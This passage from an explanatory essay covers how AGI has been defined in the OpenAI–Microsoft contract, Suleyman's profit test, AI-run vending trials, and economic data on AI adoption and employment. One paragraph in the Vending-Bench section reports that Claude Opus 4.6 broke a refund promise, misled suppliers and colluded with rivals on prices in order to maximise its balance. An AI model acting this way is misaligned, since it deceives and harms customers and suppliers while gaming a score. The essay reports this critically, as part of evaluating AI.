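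The clause became more important as Microsoft's investment grew to $13 billion, $10 billion of it in 2023. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, points out that OpenAI said in its published description of its structure that its board would determine when it had attained AGI. Microsoft could therefore lose access to the technology it had built products on through a decision by OpenAI's board, which had wide discretion under the definition.

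### A number for the lawyers

Other industries have had trouble with vague contract triggers. The early 2026 Reuters column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers receive regular payments but lose money if a disaster happens. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders spent five years in court over what their bond covered. Such bonds have since moved toward triggers anyone can check, such as wind speed at a particular place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to regulatory approval by a fixed date.

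In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes these terms from The Information's account of documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

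The $100 billion figure comes from OpenAI's finances, not from an estimate of what general intelligence would earn. OpenAI's for-profit arm capped what investors could receive, and the caps for the earliest investors totaled roughly that amount. If OpenAI had promised them twice as much, its systems would have had to be able to earn twice as much to count as AGI. The figure was reasonable as a contract term because it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay investors in full.

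OpenAI can change its profit by raising prices or training fewer models, whereas neither side of a catastrophe bond can change the wind speed. The reported wording also requires only the "ability" to generate the money. Auditors can check past profits, but judging ability requires a forecast of how many customers would pay, at what price and against which competitors. The test is therefore about potential, like Cotra's definition of transformative AI, and the two companies could have argued for years about whether it had been met.

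The Decoder summarises the same report as saying that the systems would need to generate the returns, and the two readings give very different dates for AGI. In late 2024, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. By September 2025, The Information was reporting that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion in cash through 2029. If profits were $20 billion a year from 2030, they would not total $100 billion until the end of 2034. Under the other reading, OpenAI could have claimed AGI as soon as it had a system that could plausibly earn that much, even while losing money.

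Sources also disagree about what Microsoft stood to lose by then. One person told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This seems to conflict with the published exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's licences.

### The panel, and the end of the clause

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit arm, which left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%. Under the new agreement, as OpenAI (2025) described it, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Access to the research methods would end in 2030 even without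 verification.

OpenAI therefore still had a motive to declare AGI early. Reuters puts Microsoft's share at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. If revenue were $50 billion a year, a verified declaration would save OpenAI $10 billion a year. Microsoft would get about $2.7 billion of that back through its stake, ignoring taxes, and lose the other $7.3 billion. The panel protected Microsoft against a declaration made to avoid these payments. In return, OpenAI gained the right to develop some products with other companies, and Microsoft became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

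Neither company published the panel's criteria or members. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objects that the two companies with the most money at stake had kept control of the decision. The restructuring had removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, and with it part of the basis for the $100 billion figure. In a joint statement in February 2026, the companies said their terms had not changed since October. According to Willison, the statement also said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Since the definition was private, outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included a profit figure.

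Two months later the companies stopped tying their agreement to AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the new terms as the end of the AGI clause.

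| Agreement | What counts as AGI | Who decides | What Microsoft loses at AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's wording, for a single system | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI technology |
| 2023, as reported | Ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not reported | Rights to the AGI technology, though one report says it kept them until 2030 |
| October 2025 | Not public | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, research methods and the revenue share |
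| April 2026 | No role in the published terms | Nobody | Nothing |

With fixed dates and a cap, Microsoft knows how long it will receive payments and OpenAI knows the most it will have to pay, without either company having to prove anything about intelligence. The profit figure was supposed to serve the same purpose.

Reuters cites a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI in early 2026 could depend on the company either going public or achieving AGI. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI isn't making new deals that stop at AGI, because he expects it soon. This doesn't contradict the report, in which achieving AGI could trigger investment rather than end a deal.

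### Has OpenAI declared AGI?

OpenAI has not formally declared AGI, though its leaders have come close. In late 2025, according to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. In September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Altman had called it "an irrelevant marketing term" on another podcast days earlier, according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*.

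OpenAI offered test results in support of Astra, including a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 62.7% without specialised software around the model, and that the test's organisers don't regard even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Neither score measures whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Its 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index is more relevant, and suggests that Astra falls well short of the charter's definition even for freelance projects done on a computer.

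OpenAI has described AGI in several other ways since 2018 without replacing the charter. An old version of its website, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In a court filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) describes AGI as artificial intelligence "with the ability to outperform humans" and leaves out economic value. The Decoder quotes a blog post from March 2025 in which OpenAI says it no longer sees AGI as a single moment but as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

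In 2024, OpenAI gave its staff a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. Goldman notes that AGI isn't on it. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and would rather define that goal than "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI".

In *Our principles*, published the day before the contract changed in April 2026, Altman (2026) repeated that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but did not define AGI. The German news site heise online read the document as shifting attention from future AGI to present questions about power. The charter's definition is still OpenAI's most precise one, but the contract no longer gives anyone a financial reason to find out whether a system meets it.

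### Suleyman's $100,000

Suleyman wanted a test of what an AI can do. He told Bloomberg, in remarks that Fortune (2023) reprinted, that the Turing test doesn't show whether a system understands anything or can plan over long periods. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he proposes a "modern Turing test" in which someone gives an AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months.

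Suleyman described how the test might go in Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023). The AI researches what people like and invents a product. It finds a manufacturer, perhaps in China, negotiates the price and design, and has the goods shipped straight to customers who order on Amazon or a similar site. People may help with formalities. In the book, he sets aside the legal requirements of registering a business and opening a bank account, and expects an AI to pass with a few minor human interventions before it can pass alone.

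Suleyman says a system that passes his test has "artificial capable intelligence". Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* reports that this means the ability to set goals and complete complex tasks with little human help. He considers it a nearer and more useful target than AGI. The test requires planning, research, negotiation and recovery from mistakes over months, whereas most work-sample tests last hours or days. But a system that passed would have shown its ability in only one kind of business.

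Suleyman's short wording, "make $1 million," could refer to sales or profit, so a tester would have to decide which to count. An AI that sold 40,000 gadgets at $25 each would have taken $1 million, but if each cost $26 to make, advertise and deliver, it would have lost $40,000. Fortune's version, in which the AI turns the $100,000 into $1 million, implies a profit of $900,000. A tester would also have to limit how much people help the AI, because although someone who only signs forms contributes little, someone who can refuse any purchase might save the business.

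In mid-2023, Suleyman expected an AI to pass his test within about two years. At the end of that period, the AI in the closest real trial was selling snacks at a loss.

### Shops run by an AI

Anthropic ran that trial, Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. For about a month in early 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was little more than a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers online and answered customers on the office messaging system, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

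The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to order dangerous items, but it gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, Claudius only said it would remember the request. It lost the most money on tungsten cubes. It bought them after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them for less than it had paid.

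Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. Newer models ran the shop with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a negative margin almost disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. In the same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a similar machine in its newsroom had lost hundreds of dollars after journalists talked it into giving stock away.

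Those journalists were trying to make the machine fail, as some of Anthropic's staff had been, and ordinary customers would probably have been easier to deal with. No person ran the same shop for the same customers as a comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the first loss was Claudius's fault. Still, selling below cost because someone asks nicely is a serious weakness in any market. Part of the later improvement came from tools and rules, not just from newer models, so profit measures the whole set-up.

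Andon Labs' Vending-Bench makes comparison easier by simulating the business. In the first version, from February 2025, a model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It orders stock by email and sets prices, and a program decides how much customers buy. The score is the model's net worth at the end. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but the model's worst run ended with less than the original $500. Models sometimes misread a delivery date, decided the business was failing and never recovered, and one tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

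The second version, from November 2025, covers a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. The models again start with $500.

| Vending-Bench 2 | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | about $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about $8,000 |
| Andon Labs' estimate for a good strategy | about $63,000 |

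Opus 4.6 multiplied its money by 16, more than the tenfold increase Suleyman asks for. But that took only $7,500 in profit, and the simulation gave it a machine in a good location with no competitor nearby. An owner with $100,000 could not expect the same return from 200 such machines, because the best locations would soon run out.

Opus 4.6 earned some of that money dishonestly. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with several competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. A score in dollars rewards all of this, so in a real trial someone would need to read the AI's emails as well as check its balance.

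### What a profit depends on

An AI's profit depends on what its competitors can do as well as on its own ability. Suppose an AI has a gadget made for $10 and sells it for $30, with no other costs. It has to sell 45,000 to make a profit of $900,000. If other sellers then use the same AI, find the same manufacturer and push the price down to $12, it has to sell 450,000 to make the same profit. The model is as capable as before, but it will probably fail. If good AI sellers became common, the test could get harder to pass each year even as the models improved.

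Profit also depends on capital. An AI seller with $100,000 can order in bulk and survive a bad month, while the same AI with $1,000 might go out of business before anyone noticed its product. Similarly, cheaper chips would raise OpenAI's profits without making its models more intelligent, and spending more on training would lower them.

A large profit also doesn't require AGI. Apple's net income was just under $100 billion in its 2022 financial year, mostly from selling phones.

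An AI could also pass Suleyman's test by luck. If it put the whole $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold return, it would pass 10% of the time without any business ability. If ten copies did this independently, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, so a developer who announced only the best of ten runs would probably have a pass to report.

A retail platform doesn't sell such bets, but an AI could come close to one by spending everything on a single fashionable product, and a fixed target gives it a reason to. Three invented examples show how badly the pass mark can rank strategies.

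| What happens to the $100,000 | Chance of passing | Average final sum |
|---|---|---|
| The AI makes one fair bet | 10% | $100,000 |
| The AI always doubles its money | 0% | $200,000 |
| The AI ends with $1.2 million one time in four, and otherwise with nothing | 25% | $300,000 |

Most investors would be delighted with the second AI, which never passes.

### Repeating the test

A defender of Suleyman's test can reply that repeating the trial would remove much of the luck. An AI that makes only fair bets and can't borrow has at most a 10% chance of reaching $1 million, however it divides up its bets. Its average final sum is $100,000, and the average would be higher if more than a tenth of runs ended with at least $1 million. Over ten runs, such an AI would therefore have at most a 1.3% chance of passing four or more times. If an AI did pass that often, and the developer had committed in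 advance to publishing all ten runs, luck would be a poor explanation.

Testers could report the average profit alongside the pass rate, which would give credit to the AI that always doubles its money. But averages are noisy when a few runs produce most of the profit. For the fair bet, the standard deviation of the final sum is $300,000, so it would take 225 runs to bring the standard error down to $20,000. At $100,000 each, those runs would require $22.5 million.

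Human baselines would deal with much of the rest. A tester could give experienced online sellers the same budget, months and access to suppliers as the AI. Suppose 20 people and 20 copies of the AI each try once, and two of the people and eight of the copies pass. If people and AI were equally good, a gap at least this large in the AI's favor would occur only about 3% of the time. Both groups would face the same prices and fashions, so a boom in online shopping would help both. The comparison would also be more informative over the years than a fixed $1 million target, because stronger competition would make the target harder for both groups to reach.

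But 20 copies of one model might interfere with one another by choosing the same gadget and driving down its price, which 20 different people are less likely to do. The tester could run the copies one at a time, but then the market would change between runs. A trial with 40 participants would also need $4 million in capital, though the tester might recover much of it. A simulation such as Vending-Bench costs far less to repeat, but its programmers decide how the customers behave.

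This remedy works only for tests that someone can repeat. The $100 billion clause applied to one company in one market, and nobody could have rerun OpenAI's history with a less capable model to see how much of the profit came from the AI.

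## What adoption, output and employment data show

Economists cannot observe the same economy without AI, so they compare workers, firms or periods that AI affected more with those it affected less, though other causes can produce the same differences. An impact-based definition of AGI depends on this kind of evidence. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies' revenue multiplied, while the share of American firms using AI rose by a few percentage points and national output grew at about its usual rate.

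### Revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. The Business Times reported more than $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September. Reuters, citing a single source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. None of these figures comes from audited accounts.

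Annualised revenue, or run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. A company whose monthly revenue rose steadily from $1 billion to $5 billion over a year would have a run rate of $60 billion but would have earned only about $36 billion that year. Adding up revenue across the industry can also count the same spending twice. If a software company charges a customer $100 and pays Anthropic $70 of that for the model, the two companies report $170 between them.

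If the latest reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of about $135 billion, or a little over 0.1% of world output. Cotra's figure for the leading AI companies in December 2025 was about 0.03%. Revenue has grown very fast from a small base, but it measures what customers pay, not what they gain. A law firm might pay $100,000 for a system that saves it $1 million, or for one that its staff stop using after a month.

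### Adoption and company results

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. Both figures come from the same question, which matters because a small change in wording can shift the result by more than four points. If the share kept rising by half a point a month, half of American firms would be using AI in early 2031.

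The figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI. A firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot gives the same answer as a firm that has handed its customer service to AI. Counting firms also gives a two-person roofing company as much weight as a supermarket chain, so adoption weighted by workers could be quite different.

Large companies have gone further. The consultancy McKinsey reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises Upwork, says in an Upwork press release (2026) that he and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives and found that most of the executives' firms had seen little measurable impact from AI.

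Both surveys record what managers believe, and few managers can separate AI's effect on earnings from everything else that happened that year. Firms may also be in the early dip of the productivity J-curve, paying for a reorganisation that hasn't yet raised output.

Earnings could stay flat even if AI worked very well, because competing firms that all save money with it may have to pass the savings on to clients. McKinsey's 37% is therefore better evidence of who keeps the gains than of their size.

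### Freelance work

A client who hires freelancers has no staff to retrain or departments to reorganise. If AI can write a product description, the client can use it instead of posting the job. AI should therefore affect freelance marketplaces sooner than payrolls.

Listings for some freelance work fell soon after generative AI tools appeared. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings posted between July 2021 and July 2023. After ChatGPT launched, listings for work that seemed easy to automate fell by 21% compared with listings for manual-intensive work. The fall came within eight months, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, and listings for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

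Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's 21%, because that study counted listings and used different categories of work.

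Siddiq and Zhang focused on how clients choose freelancers. They found that a freelancer's education, work history, client ratings and profile became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. UCLA Anderson Review's explanation is that AI narrows the gap between what highly skilled and less experienced freelancers can produce, so clients treat them as more interchangeable. Another possible explanation is that most freelancers now write their profiles with AI, so a polished profile is weaker evidence of skill than it used to be, even if skill matters as much as ever.

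Some of the steepest falls in the exposed categories may have little to do with exposure. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, and projects across the whole platform by 19.1%. Entry-level projects therefore fell by about 13% relative to the platform total. The wider decline might also be due to AI, since Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Clients might also have moved to other platforms or had less money to spend.

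OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study in November 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* presents it as showing demand shifting between services, with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. The study compares job postings that involve AI with other postings in the same subcategory and month, using data up to April 2026. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the main results:

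| AI-related work compared with other work | Difference |
|---|---|
| Budget for fixed-price projects | about 52% higher |
| Posted hourly rate | 1.5% higher |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days of hourly contracts | about 41% more |

Clients seem to be paying for bigger projects, with almost no hourly premium. The three rows come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be combined to calculate one worker's pay. They also don't show that AI made any project bigger. Connecting a chatbot to a customer database inherently takes more hours than correcting a web page.

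Four months earlier, Upwork had reported that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. That figure measures earnings and the 1.5% measures posted rates, but the controls probably explain much of the difference. AI work is common in well-paid fields such as software, and comparing within each field removes that advantage. Both companies also benefit if people believe AI creates work for freelancers, which is a reason to trust the adjusted figure more than the unadjusted one.

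### Code written and software released

Software companies adopted AI early, and their output is easy to count. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Bottleneck tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose writing code takes up a share s of the work behind a release, AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. Releases then rise by a factor of

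1 / ((1 − s) + s/2.8)

which equals 1.3 when s is about 0.36. So the two figures fit together if writing code is a little over a third of the work and people still do the planning, reviewing and testing at their old speed. The 180% is the top of a range, however, and a smaller speed-up would imply a larger share for coding.

Coding activity may also be a poor measure of useful work. Long files that a programmer commits with an AI assistant would count as activity even if a colleague later deleted them. The download figures may also reflect a limit outside the software industry, since people have only so much time to try new programs. An impact-based definition would give very different results for the same AI depending on whether it counted code, releases or downloads.

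### Employment

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs in the United States concerns young workers. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had declined by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the gap was 19%.

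A relative gap can open up without anyone losing a job. If the number of young programmers stays at 100 while the number of young care workers rises from 100 to 123, there are 19% fewer programmers than care workers. The gap also doesn't show what caused it. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, so hiring of young programmers might have fallen even without AI.

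Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done on a computer, and many of them went remote after 2020. New graduates are harder to train remotely, so employers may have come to prefer experienced staff. To separate this effect from that of AI, a researcher could compare exposed jobs that stayed in the office with those that went remote.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that make it less clear that AI is reducing employment. In the most direct test, Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers, the decline should be largest at the firms that use it. Davis (2026) found that employment in US sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged since late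 2022, but that wages had not fallen. Wages usually fall when employers want fewer workers.

Studies of industries sometimes find the opposite of studies of occupations. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a paper on firms replacing labour with AI, cites a comparison across US states and industries in which sectors more exposed to AI gained employment and wages relative to others, particularly for younger and more educated workers. Both results could be true. If a software company stops hiring junior programmers and hires twice as many salespeople instead, employment rises in an exposed industry but falls in an exposed occupation.

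European data suggest that AI may affect older workers as well as young ones. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, which compares job vacancies in more and less exposed occupations within the same sector. From the launch of ChatGPT to the third quarter of 2026, vacancy growth was lower by 12.4% in France, 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden for each extra 10 percentage points of exposure. In France, the shortfall was about the same for jobs requiring less than a year's experience as for those requiring more than four years.

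Comparing occupations within a sector rules out some other causes, such as a slump that affects every job in banking. But the French gap was already visible in the third quarter of 2023, when few firms had gone beyond trying chatbots. Employers may have held back because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have started the decline. Coface's economists say their results don't isolate AI's contribution.

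Little of this shows up in the national unemployment rate. The economist Luis Garicano, in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*, puts the US rate at 4.1%, half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out and lower than at any time between February 1970 and September 1999. That is strong evidence against mass unemployment so far, but it does little to rule out a problem for graduates. If two million young people would normally hold the most exposed jobs and 19% of them were out of work, that would be 380,000 people, or about 0.2% of the American labour force.

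### Productivity and growth

US GDP grew about 2% in 2025, and output per hour grew slightly faster, according to official statistics. Statisticians don't publish AI's share of either figure, so estimates come from economic models. Karger and colleagues cite two that differ widely. In an analysis using the Wharton Budget Model, AI raises US productivity and output by a total of 1.5% by 2035. The OECD expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The top of that range would add up to about 14%.

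Growth figures would take a long time to show which of them was right. Suppose growth without AI averages 2% but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1/√n points, and an effect has to be about twice that size to be distinguishable from ordinary variation.

| Growth added by AI each year | Years of data needed to see it |
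|---|---|
| 0.15 points (roughly the Wharton estimate) | 178 |
| 0.4 points (bottom of the OECD range) | 25 |
| 1.3 points (top of the OECD range) | 3 |
| 18 points (enough to reach Cotra's threshold) | 1 |

GDP data can therefore rule out growth of the kind Cotra described, and they do for 2025, but they can't yet show whether a technology is useful. Economists don't expect that to change soon. Karger and colleagues asked five groups, including academic economists and staff at AI companies, to forecast growth under different assumptions about AI. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, half a percentage point above the typical medium-run official and private forecasts.

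Karger and colleagues also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the economists predicted growth of only 3.5% a year. Ordinary growth would therefore give someone who shares their view little reason to doubt what AI can do. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement over what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the spread in long-run forecasts than disagreement over how fast AI will improve.

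### The same months on a capability index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* explains that this works because the scores are highly correlated: a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. In essence, Epoch fits a curve of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

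where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and k is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. An old model and a new one can then go on the same scale without having taken the same tests, provided that other models link the tests together.

The best score on the index rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

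| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, unaudited | over $20 billion (2025) | nearly $70 billion, as reported (September 2026) |
| American firms using AI | 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
| Large companies scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Companies reporting any effect on earnings | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |

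The 22% rise in adoption can't be compared with a percentage rise in capability, because the zero point and unit size of Epoch's capability scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every C and every D in Epoch's formula doesn't change its output, and neither does doubling them all and halving k, so a rise from 150 to 167 can't meaningfully be called an 11% increase. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends looking at adoption, economic impact or willingness to pay instead, because these measures are generally more meaningful, though they lag and are harder to collect.

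The index shows that AI progress did not slow while earnings and employment showed no response. Developers can inflate the index somewhat by tuning their models to the tests. Epoch calls the extreme case "benchmaxxing", in which a model's scores rise while its actual ability lags.

### Slow adoption or overstated ability

The gap between the index and the economy may exist because firms are slow to use AI systems that can already do a great deal of paid work. Alternatively, benchmarks may overstate what the systems can do, and firms may already be using them about as much as their abilities justify.

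| What to observe | If adoption is slow | If benchmarks overstate ability |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that keeps the same model for two years | Gains keep growing as it reorganises | Gains level off early |
| New firms that organise their work around AI | Far more output per worker than older rivals | Little advantage |
| Staff time spent correcting AI's work | Falls to what a colleague's work would need | Stays high after the firm has reorganised |
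| Freelance clients, who have little to reorganise | Soon stop buying work that AI can do | Keep buying it |

The clearest of these tests is for a firm to keep using the same model, because any later improvement must then come from the firm itself. Few firms would volunteer, since a better model comes out every few months. A large company could instead give half its offices a new model and keep the other half on the old one for a year, while every office changed its procedures in the same way.

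There are good reasons to think benchmarks overstate ability, some of them historical. Most researchers who worked on language models in 2016 didn't expect them to do economically useful tasks, so they designed tests that were simple and cheap to mark. Newer tests are much closer to paid work, but Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, and found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

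The third test they reviewed, APEX-Agents, shows roughly how much this matters. According to The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, published in March 2026, the latest models completed 78% of legal tasks and 64% of finance tasks when each task was a fixed list of steps. When the models had to work as agents, moving between several programs and complicated files, the best succeeded about 25% of the time, or 40% after several attempts. They usually failed because they lost track of the task as their own actions changed the files.

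Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports on a study in which GDPval covered 47.8% of work activities, the most of any agent benchmark studied. All the benchmarks together covered 56.5%.

METR's task lengths are based on a 50% success rate, and few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* estimates that requiring higher reliability can reduce a one-hour task length to under six minutes. It also points out that real tasks are bundled with others and depend on context that METR's tasks don't require.

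Paid repair work suggests that some AI output isn't good enough, but demand for repairs can grow even while AI improves. Search Engine Journal reports that listings on Freelancer.com for correcting AI-generated work rose by 87% between August 2025 and June 2026. One freelancer spent two to three hours fixing each card in an AI-generated tarot deck. If clients generate 100 illustrations and 40 need fixing, and a year later they generate 300 and 60 need fixing, demand for repairs has risen by half although the failure rate has halved. Estimating the failure rate would require dividing the listings by the amount of AI work that clients commission, which nobody has counted.

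The freelance market is the most useful place to compare the two readings because slow reorganisation explains little there. Siddiq and Zhang's data end in March 2026, when demand in exposed categories was down by about 7%. The best agent known to have been tested on the Remote Labor Index by then could complete about 4% of its projects. The index covers different work from the exposed categories, so the numbers need not match, but neither suggests that clients were still paying people for much freelance work that AI could do. Limited AI ability therefore explains why demand fell only modestly in that period, with slow adoption adding little to the explanation.

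Coding seems to be a different case. Programmers used the tools heavily and wrote far more code, but releases rose much less because the systems were good at only part of the job and the rest of the work limited releases. Neither slow adoption nor weak models explains that gap. Health care may be different again, since privacy rules can keep a capable scheduling system out of a doctor's office.

Most of the economic data also predate the strongest models. Census's latest figure is from July 2026, and OpenAI and Upwork's data stop in April. The best score on the Remote Labor Index doubled again in November, to 41% by Anthropic's own account. If that score holds up and agents of this quality are cheap to use, clients should soon stop posting a good share of the kinds of projects the index tests. If demand for design, video and data work on Upwork is much the same at the end of 2027, it would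 be more likely that the test had overstated what the agents could do than that clients had been slow to adopt them.
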